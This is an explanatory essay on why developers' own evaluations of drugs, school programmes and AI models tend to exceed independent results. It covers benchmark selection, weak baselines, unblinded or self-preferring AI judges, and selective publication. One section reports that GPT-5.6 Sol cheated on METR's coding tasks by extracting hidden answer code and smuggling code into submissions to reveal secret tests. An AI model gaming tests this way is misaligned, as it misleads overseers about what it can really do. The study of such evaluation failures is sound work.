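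Other estimates of the share due to uneven gains are higher. In an earlier version of the same paper, with 45 effect sizes from 30 studies, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.15 after adjustments that also covered whether the gains were on easy or hard questions. Halpin, in *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, attributes 68% of the gap to effects on particular questions. His averages are 0.30 for researcher-made tests and 0.05 for independent ones. His method discounts outlying questions, which in one example lowers an effect from 0.157 to 0.055. Gilbert and Soland adjust only for how much the questions vary overall, which may be why they explain less of the gap. The estimates run from 15% to 68%, so the share isn't settled, but researcher-made tests give larger effects in all three analyses.

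Drug trials raise the same question, because a depression score is also a sum of separate items. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of analysis to trials of SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac. The trials scored patients on the 17 items of the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression. A total score does not show which symptoms the drug relieved. The method also estimates how far the result would carry over to a scale with different items.

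### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of benchmarks

AI developers can usually choose from hundreds of existing benchmarks, so they can influence a comparison without writing a test themselves. An evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, shows how much the choice can matter. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

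On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the benchmarks in CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it was closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI therefore put V4 about eight months behind the most capable models available, which is about six months further behind than DeepSeek's benchmarks suggested.

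CAISI ran the model on its own rented computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. As a check, it repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the developer's score. A faulty set-up is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, at least on tests where the model only answers questions. This is less certain for tests where the model works through a long task with tools, because CAISI used its own harness and limits for those.

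To combine its benchmarks into one number, CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as Ho and colleagues, but for single tasks and without a separate slope for each benchmark. The probability that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is again the logistic function. A computer program finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

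Under this formula, the odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI reports capability in points, and 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. V4 has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, so the ratio is

10^((999 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 3.1

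If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 76% chance. If V4 has a 10% chance, Opus should have about a 26% chance. CAISI gives margins of error of 28 points for V4 and 27 for Opus. If those errors are independent, the true ratio of Opus's odds of solving a task to V4's is probably between about 2.5 and 3.9.

The scores on individual benchmarks are much less uniform:

| Benchmark | What the model does | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Opus lead (points) |
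|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 17 |
| PortBench | Rewrites programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | −1 |
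| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 72% | −2 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | −2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | −5 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first three rows, where V4 averages 41% and Opus 56%. On the other six benchmarks, V4 averages 88% and Opus 87%. DeepSeek's technical report included none of the first three benchmarks. This resembles the ten-question test, except that the developer left out the questions its product did badly on. A buyer who saw only the other six scores would reasonably have concluded that the two models were equal.

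Chance cannot easily explain the 16-point lead on PortBench. CAISI later listed a standard error of 5.4 points for V4's PortBench score in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model. The lead is well beyond that, although Opus's score also has an error. The one-point lead on GPQA is too small to distinguish from chance, since V4's standard error there is about 2 points.

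Opus's largest advantage over V4 on the nine benchmarks is on ARC-AGI-2, where the odds are 1.70 for Opus and 0.85 for V4, a factor of 2 rather than 3. The threefold figure applies to individual tasks, and averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks it. For example, a model that solves a third of a benchmark's tasks 1% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 99% of the time averages 50%. A second model with three times the odds on every task has rates of about 3%, 75% and 99.7%, and averages 59%. The odds calculated from the two averages differ by a factor of only 1.45, because the models' success rates barely differ on the easiest and hardest tasks.

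The single number also doesn't show what V4 is good at. CAISI's formula gives Opus about three times V4's odds of success on any task, but V4 scored higher on all three competition mathematics tests. The 199-point difference is therefore misleading for someone choosing a model for mathematics.

The overall figure also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and then the benchmarks within each area equally. Of the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive the only one for cybersecurity, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench counts for a tenth. These are the three benchmarks on which V4 did badly, and together they make up half the total, while each mathematics test makes up a fifteenth. This weighting is reasonable because three similar mathematics tests shouldn't count three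 times, but an evaluator who weighted all nine benchmarks equally would have found a smaller lag.

Item response theory may be less reliable for AI models than for pupils. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that school exams have many test-takers and few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. In 18,000 simulated conditions, the estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings when the models were few or unevenly spread in ability. CAISI's 35 models are a small set by the standards of school testing. Its ranking could still be correct, but the true uncertainty may be larger than the stated margin of 28 points.

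### The dispute over CAISI's tests

CAISI has no financial tie to DeepSeek, but it belongs to a government that wants American AI companies to lead. The technology news site The Decoder wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that the center "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's description of the renamed center supports that suspicion. Its tasks include assessing the systems of "adversary" countries and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. The center is therefore closer to a rival company in Oostrom's drug trials than to a neutral agency, although it sells no models itself.

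The critics also object to private tests. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, and only a limited number of outside parties have access to the ARC-AGI-2 set. DeepSeek and most others therefore can't repeat the tests or check whether the tasks were fair. CAISI relies on these two tests because developers can't train on private questions.

The third benchmark with a large gap, CTF-Archive, provides some evidence that secrecy is not responsible for the gaps. CAISI also wrote this benchmark but describes it as public in the GLM-5.2 report, and V4 trails Opus on it by 14 points. The evidence is incomplete because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and used its formula to estimate the results for the rest.

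CAISI's main defence is that it fixed its benchmarks in advance and did not choose any because of V4's results. If so, it could not have searched for tests that V4 would fail, which is a substantial advantage over a developer who chooses benchmarks after seeing the scores. The set may still have been unbalanced, since an evaluator can commit in advance to tests of hacking and long software tasks while expecting American models to do well on them. CAISI's statement also doesn't cover how the benchmarks were weighted, and the evaluation cites no dated public plan that an outsider could check.

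One of CAISI's charts exaggerates the contrast between DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks and CAISI's. From its own set, CAISI included only the benchmarks on which V4 lags behind American models. CAISI's overall eight-month estimate does not have this problem because it uses the whole set, including the mathematics tests on which V4 did well.

Some of CAISI's other findings favoured the Chinese model. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. An evaluator determined to make V4 look bad would probably have presented these findings differently, but there could still have been a milder bias in the choice of tests.

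The Decoder also cites the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In that index, the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same over time, while CAISI's chart shows it widening. This difference in trend does not settle whether V4 itself was two months or eight months behind.

Chinese sources have a stake too. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Both countries had newer models by then. A 3% gap is also compatible with a lag of many months if it comes from benchmarks on which every strong model scores close to 100%.

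### Which benchmarks developers publish

DeepSeek's selective choice of benchmarks is normal for the industry. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer and 89 appeared for just one model. The most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the tenth most frequent in 24.5%. Someone comparing two companies' models from their announcements will often find few tests in common.

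A developer who chooses which benchmark results to publish can make its model appear better than an equally capable rival, even if every published score is accurate. The gap between the two models' scores might vary by chance from one benchmark to the next, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer runs both models on ten benchmarks and publishes the five most favorable to its own, its model will appear nearly 4 points ahead on average. The rival could publish the other five and claim a similar lead.

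Baack and colleagues did not have developers' unpublished scores, so their counts can't show how often this happens. The variety also has innocent explanations. Benchmarks go out of date quickly as models improve, and 71.9% of those in the announcements were at most about three years old. Companies also build models for different purposes, and a model that handles audio needs tests that a text-only model does not.

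Developers also write some of the benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found 36 that a developer had created, alone or with others, and then used to announce its own model. More than half dated from 2025, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks in the announcements, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

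It's less clear that developers get inflated scores on tests they wrote themselves in AI than in education. A school programme and its test may share content that the comparison pupils never saw, whereas an AI company's published benchmark is open to every other company's models. CAISI's set includes two benchmarks from OpenAI, FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first on both, but it also came first or tied for first on the other seven benchmarks in the table. A company could still design a benchmark around the skills it has been training, and these scores are too few to rule that out.

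Doubts about a benchmark's quality do not seem to stop developers from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

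Developers are also inconsistent about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did the same. Others listed it under reasoning or under the ability to act as an agent. A company can therefore claim strength in reasoning from a score that another company would report as coding.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, harmful behaviour or resistance to attack. But Baack and colleagues did not examine model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, where developers usually put such results.

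## What the product is compared with and who marks the results

Even on a fair test, a result depends on the comparator, which is the treatment, method or model that the product has to beat. Suppose a new drug and an established one each improve symptoms by 0.50 standard deviations over placebo when doctors prescribe them well. If a trial uses a dose of the established drug that achieves only 0.30, the new drug wins by 0.20. Every measurement in the trial is correct, and a repeat with the same doses should give the same result.

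### Rival doses in antipsychotic trials

Around 2000, several companies were selling newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia and testing them against each other's products. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of them funded by drug companies. They masked the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts, and two physicians who did not know the sponsors judged which drug had done better overall. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts rated. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for the trial.

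The circular ranking in the title can't be correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009) pooled 78 trials and found a consistent order among the three drugs, with olanzapine first, risperidone second and quetiapine third.

Heres and colleagues read the full reports for features that could have favoured the sponsor, and the doses are the most concrete example. Studies in the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more movement side effects and worked no better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, while competitors' trials consistently used more, sometimes up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although Heres and colleagues considered 20 mg its most effective dose.

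How quickly doctors can raise the dose matters too. They have to increase risperidone or clozapine gradually, but they can start olanzapine at full strength. In a trial of a few weeks, patients on risperidone or clozapine spend much of the time below their best dose.

Recruitment can also bias a trial against an older drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials compared several of the newer drugs with it, so some patients had probably already tried it without success. The reports seldom say whether the researchers excluded such patients.

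Other trials were designed only to show that the sponsor's drug was not much worse than its rival. In two of them, the drug had to keep just over 60% of the rival's effect to meet that standard. If the rival lowers a symptom score by 20 points, the sponsor's drug passes if the data rule out a reduction of less than about 12 points. Readers can't infer this margin from the word "equivalent" in the abstract.

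Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative. Most of the problems were subtle, and only repeating each trial without the problem could show how much it had mattered.

Later evidence suggests that sponsorship affects the conclusions of these trials more than it affects the measured relief of symptoms. Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024), in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*, pooled trials that compared two active drugs. In the blinded trials, the sponsor's drug had no advantage on overall symptoms (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.04). Oostrom also found no clear sponsorship effect for antipsychotics on their own.

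The sponsors' drugs did better on some side effects. Fewer of the patients taking them needed medicine for movement problems, with the odds differing by a factor of about 1.8, and the drugs raised prolactin, a hormone that some antipsychotics increase, by less than their rivals did. Excessive doses of the rival could explain both results. However, many of the differences in movement problems came from comparisons with haloperidol, an older antipsychotic that often causes such problems, so the newer drugs may have been easier to tolerate. Researchers can declare an overall winner in an abstract based on side effects alone, which is one way the sponsors' drugs could have won 27 times out of 30 with no average difference in symptoms.

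### Untuned baselines in machine learning

In machine learning the comparator is usually called a baseline, and the equivalent of a poor dose is poor tuning. Most methods have settings that researchers must choose, such as how fast the program learns. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary with the settings chosen, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 50 settings for the new method, keeps the best score, and tries only one setting for the baseline will report a lead of about 2.2 points on average.

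Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked for this problem in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They tried to reproduce the published results of 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and succeeded with seven. They ran each of the seven with its authors' code, data and best reported settings. For comparison, they also ran simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and tuned each of these over 35 rounds.

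The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method, which also uses no neural network.

One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), whose authors had reported that it beat every baseline on three datasets. They had not said how they tuned those baselines. The table shows how often each method's top five suggestions included an item that the user had in fact chosen and the researchers had held back:

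| Dataset | CMN | Best simple personalised method | Same popular items for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike-a | 80.7% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Pinterest | 68.7% | 70.2% | 16.7% |
| Epinions | 42.0% | 38.2% | 54.3% |

On the Epinions dataset, CMN beat the simple personalised methods, but a list of the most popular items, the same for every user, beat CMN by 12 points. The original paper had not compared CMN with such a list.

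In the extended study *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) got 12 neural methods to run and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

The re-tests also have weaknesses. In the first study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues retuned the simple methods but kept the neural methods at their published settings. If those settings were not the best, the neural methods may be better than they looked. The 11 methods that the team could not reproduce may also be better or worse than the seven it could.

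A baseline can also be weak because it runs on older components. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined methods that teach a program to place similar images close together so that it can find matches. Papers over the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. One widely cited 2017 paper built its method on a network called ResNet50 and compared it with methods built on the weaker GoogleNet. Before this training, ResNet50 found a correct first match for 48.7% of images in a set of bird photographs, against 41.1% for GoogleNet. On a set of car photographs, the figures were 43.5% and 33.9%. Much of the reported gain therefore probably came from the stronger network.

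Musgrave and colleagues also found that in most papers, the researchers had no separate data for tuning. They checked accuracy on the test images at intervals during training and reported the best value. The best of many checks is partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to new images. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned each without the test images, most performed about equally well. The team judged the real progress "marginal at best".

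Equation solving has a similar history. In *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers claiming that a machine-learning method beat standard numerical methods for simulating fluids. They judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Conventional solvers take longer to reach higher precision, so an author can make one look slow by demanding far more precision from it than the new method delivers. We can't tell from the 79% how many of the 60 methods would have lost a fair comparison.

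### Prompts and old scores in model announcements

AI companies can make a rival's model look weaker without running it, by comparing their own score with one the rival got under less favourable conditions. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes how OpenAI presented GPT-4o's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o scored 88.7% when prompted to reason step by step, which usually raises scores. The rivals' scores in the same chart came from tests without that prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the prompt for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it.

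When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. On a coding test, for example, the announcement gave Opus 84.9% and GPT-4 67%. According to Chan, GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan doesn't consider Anthropic's choice unreasonable, since the GPT-4 scores were OpenAI's own published figures and a footnote mentioned higher ones. He also thought from using the models that Opus was slightly better, which would make the announcement's conclusion right despite the outdated comparison.

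Giving every model the same prompt does not fully solve the problem. Google's PaLM often did worse when told to reason step by step, so a shared prompt with that instruction would have understated its ability.

### Markers who know which treatment is which

After a trial, someone has to decide how well each patient, pupil or model did. Rating how depressed a patient seems leaves much more room for opinion than reading a blood test, and an assessor who knows which patients got the new drug may score them more generously without meaning to.

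The best way to measure this is to have two assessors judge the same patients, with only one assessor knowing who received the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes*, found 21 trials that did this for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds ratios from assessors who knew the treatment were on average 36% more favourable to it, with a confidence interval from 4% to 57%. For example, if blinded assessors found that the odds of a bad outcome were 0.80 times those in the comparison group, assessors who knew the treatment would find that they were about 0.51 times.

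A companion review in 2013 covered 16 trials that used rating scales. The unblinded assessors' effect sizes were 0.23 standard deviations larger than the blinded assessors', an exaggeration of 68%, though the interval runs from 14% to 230%. Because both groups of assessors saw the same patients, differences in dose, care or recruitment can't explain the gap.

Leucht and colleagues found no such general difference for antipsychotics. They compared 155 blinded trials with 28 open ones, in which everyone knew which drug each patient was taking. None of the 17 drug comparisons on overall symptoms differed clearly between the two kinds of trial. Across all outcomes, 12 of their 122 tests had a p-value below 0.1, almost exactly the number expected by chance.

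These two sets of findings are compatible. Leucht and colleagues had to compare different trials with different patients, and 28 open trials are too few to rule out a moderate bias. Both groups in their trials also received a real drug, so the assessors may have had weaker expectations about which group would do better than if one had received a placebo. In an earlier analysis by the same team, newer antipsychotics beat older ones on symptoms such as withdrawal by 0.5 standard deviations in open trials and by 0.2 in blinded ones. Most of those open trials came from mainland China, where the team has wider doubts about research quality, so the lack of blinding may not have caused the larger difference.

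Unblinded marking can inflate independent researchers' results as well as developers', because academics who believe in a treatment can mark generously. In Cochrane's review, company drug trials met the standard for blinding more often than other trials. In drug research, unblinded marking may therefore inflate independent results more than company results and make the evaluation gap look smaller than it is.

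### AI models as judges

Many AI tests require an essay, an analysis or a set of files, which can't be marked with an answer key. Developers and outside evaluators often have another AI model mark this work because it is quick and cheap. Sometimes the judge is also one of the models in the test, or comes from the same company as one of them. Evaluators can hide the models' names, but the judge may still give higher marks to work in a style like its own, which researchers call self-preference.

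A high score for itself is not enough to show that a judge has this bias, because the judge may be lenient with everyone or may really be the best model. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, remove both possibilities with a double subtraction:

self-preference = (A − B) − (C − D)

A is the judge's average score for its own work, and B is its average score for all the other models. C and D are the other judges' average scores for the same two sets of work. A strict judge lowers both A and B, so its strictness cancels out in A − B. If the model's work really is better than the rest, the other judges will also score it higher, and subtracting C − D removes that difference.

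The scores come from a test that the company K-Dense built from 178 requests by users of its scientific software. Nine models attempted each request, and three judges marked the results from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, were also contestants. The averages that Brueckner and colleagues report give these values for Sol:

(7.90 − 5.05) − (8.11 − 6.09) = 0.83

Sol rated its own work 2.85 points above everyone else's, while the other two judges put the difference at 2.02, so Sol favored its own work by 0.83 points. Calculated the same way, Grok's self-preference was 0.11.

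Sol's 0.83 is large compared with the differences between the best models. Sol finished first on the average of all three judges, 0.42 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If Sol's developer had used Sol as the only judge, it would have reported a lead of 1.50 points. An outsider using only Grok, or only the third judge, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, would have reported that Opus was slightly ahead.

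The formula can't show that Sol was wrong. Sol gave Opus 6.40 while each of the other judges gave it more than 8, and this gap accounts for most of the disagreement at the top. Sol was the strictest of the three judges and may have noticed real faults in Opus's work that the others missed. A model may also work to the same standards it marks by, and so avoid the faults it penalises. No human expert marked any of the work. Sol also ranks a sibling model higher than the other judges do, and Brueckner and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this is honest disagreement or favouritism.

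Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, measured self-preference in more judges. Eleven openly available models answered questions about images, and each of them then marked the answers of all eleven against a reference answer. For each pair of judge and model, the researchers calculated

residual = score − model's average − judge's average + overall average

where the model's average covers all its judges and the judge's average covers all the models it marked. The residual is what remains after allowing for how good the model is and how lenient the judge is. All eleven models had a positive residual when they marked themselves, with an average of 2.6 percentage points. Each model's verdict on itself is part of the averages being subtracted, which shrinks the residual a little, so the underlying self-preference is nearer 2.9 points.

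The smallest residual was 0.5 points. The largest was 12.9, for the weakest model in the study, so self-marking would have helped that model catch up with better ones. The 2.6 points can't be compared directly with the 0.83 from K-Bench, because the first is based on the share of answers marked correct and the second on a ten-point scale. A judge with a reference answer also has less room for personal preference than one applying K-Bench's written criteria.

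Differences in leniency between the judges were much larger than self-preference. The most lenient of the eleven judges accepted 72.0% of all answers and the strictest 40.4%. If a developer and an outside evaluator use different judges, their scores for the same model could differ by tens of points even if neither judge shows any self-preference. Comparing models under a single judge removes most of that problem, and a panel reduces the influence of any one judge. In a check on 400 conversations, the majority verdict of the eleven agreed with human markers 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

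### When a model cheats on the test

Markers also need a rule for answers that a model obtained by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day.

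METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

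| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, the tasks and the recorded attempts are the same. Each estimate is the task length at which the success rate falls to half. If cheating counts as failure, that length is around 11 hours. If it counts as success, Sol passes so many of the long tasks that the estimate lies far beyond the longest task in the test, and METR has to extrapolate. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

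Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer who wants work done as instructed, and by that rule Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But the rule may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task properly without it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

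METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

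## Which results get published

METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with the same estimates could have published only the highest without misreporting it. This selection is enough to create a gap between developers' results and those of independent evaluators, even if every trial has a fair test, a strong comparator and blinded markers.

### How a filter inflates honest results

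Suppose many teams each run a careful trial of a reading programme whose true effect is 0.20. With 400 pupils per trial the standard error is about 0.10, so by chance some teams will get 0.05 and others 0.35. Now suppose journals accept only positive, statistically significant results, which here means results above 1.96 standard errors, or 0.196. About 52% of the trials pass. Their average comes from the formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with one end cut off:

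average published effect = μ + s × φ(a) ÷ (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) ÷ s

Here μ is the true effect, s is the standard error and c is the cut-off. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the share of the curve that lies above a. In the example a is −0.04, which gives

0.20 + 0.10 × 0.399 ÷ 0.516 ≈ 0.28

If a second team repeats one of the published trials exactly and reports whatever it finds, its result will average 0.20, which is 28% lower. Almost half of such repeats won't reach significance. The smaller the trials, the worse the inflation:

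| Pupils per trial | Standard error | Share of trials published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |

The drop in a repeated trial occurs because the first result had to pass a filter to be published and the second did not. The original team would see the same average drop if it ran its own trial again, so a fall from 0.28 to 0.20 is not evidence against a developer.

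Selective publication widens the evaluation gap only if developers' results are filtered more strictly than independent ones or come from smaller trials. It can also reverse the gap. For example, if companies run trials of 400 people, academics run trials of 100, and journals apply the same filter to both, the published effects will average 0.28 for companies and 0.50 for academics.

### Antidepressant trials at the regulator and in journals

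To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the plans before the trials start. The FDA's files therefore show the results before anyone chose which to publish. In 2008 Erick Turner's group compared those files with the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013.

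| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Median patients per trial | about 148 | about 440 |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 37 | 15 |
| Of those, trials that journals reported as such | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Average effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Journals overstated the older drugs' effect by 0.10, or about a third. The drugs' makers supplied both sets of results, so the gap reflects what happens between the end of a trial and its publication, rather than a difference between companies and independent researchers.

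Companies can hide a disappointing trial or publish it in a way that makes the results look better. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later analysis of the 2008 data, 23 of the 74 trials went unpublished. The effect of nefazodone was 41% lower in the FDA's data than in the journal articles. The effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10% lower even though all of its trials were published, so that difference must come from how the articles presented the results.

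The newer drugs provide an example of each method. The FDA's files contain seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the files. Two negative trials of desvenlafaxine were published in a single article that pooled them, departed from the planned method of handling patients who dropped out, and reported a statistically significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the planned method, they found an effect size of 0.10, which chance could explain.

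The inflation halved between the two groups of drugs, from 0.10 to 0.05, but this alone doesn't show that companies became more open. The newer trials were about three times as large, and selection inflates the results of larger trials less. If companies had published only significant results in both periods, and each trial compared two equal groups, the formula gives an inflation of about 0.14 for trials of 148 patients with a true effect of 0.31, and about 0.05 for trials of 440 patients with a true effect of 0.24. The share of failed trials that were openly reported rose from 11% to 47%, which is better evidence of openness. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting for the two drugs approved in 2013.

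They think trial registration and the 2007 US law on reporting results probably played a major part in the change, though lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought much of it about anyway. Enforcement of the law has been lax, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines has not been collected.

In a second analysis, limited to doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the newer drugs' effect was 0.33 in both sources, so there was no inflation. But the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so this analysis leaves out many of the disappointing results that companies would have had reason to hide.

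Few fields have a complete record like the FDA's. Oostrom had no such record for most of the trials in her sample, so she could only give a wide range for how much selective publication contributed.

### The best of many attempts

An AI developer can do more than withhold failures. It can produce dozens of versions of a model, test them all and publish the best score. Suppose n versions are equally good and chance gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best score will on average be too high by

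n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

because the best score is x when one version scores x and the other n − 1 score lower. For two versions the result is 0.56 standard deviations. It rises to 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the first few extra versions matter most.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but versions of one model tend to get the same benchmark questions right and wrong. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve the inflation. Errors are closer to independent when a different set of people judges each version, as on Arena, a leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, in this case the odds of winning a vote.

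*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. The researchers found that developers could test unreleased versions on the site under anonymous labels, see the scores and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

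Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is what one would expect from chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so two identical models will typically differ by about 12. With that much error, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high. A model with a 21-point lead wins 53% of votes instead of 50%. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

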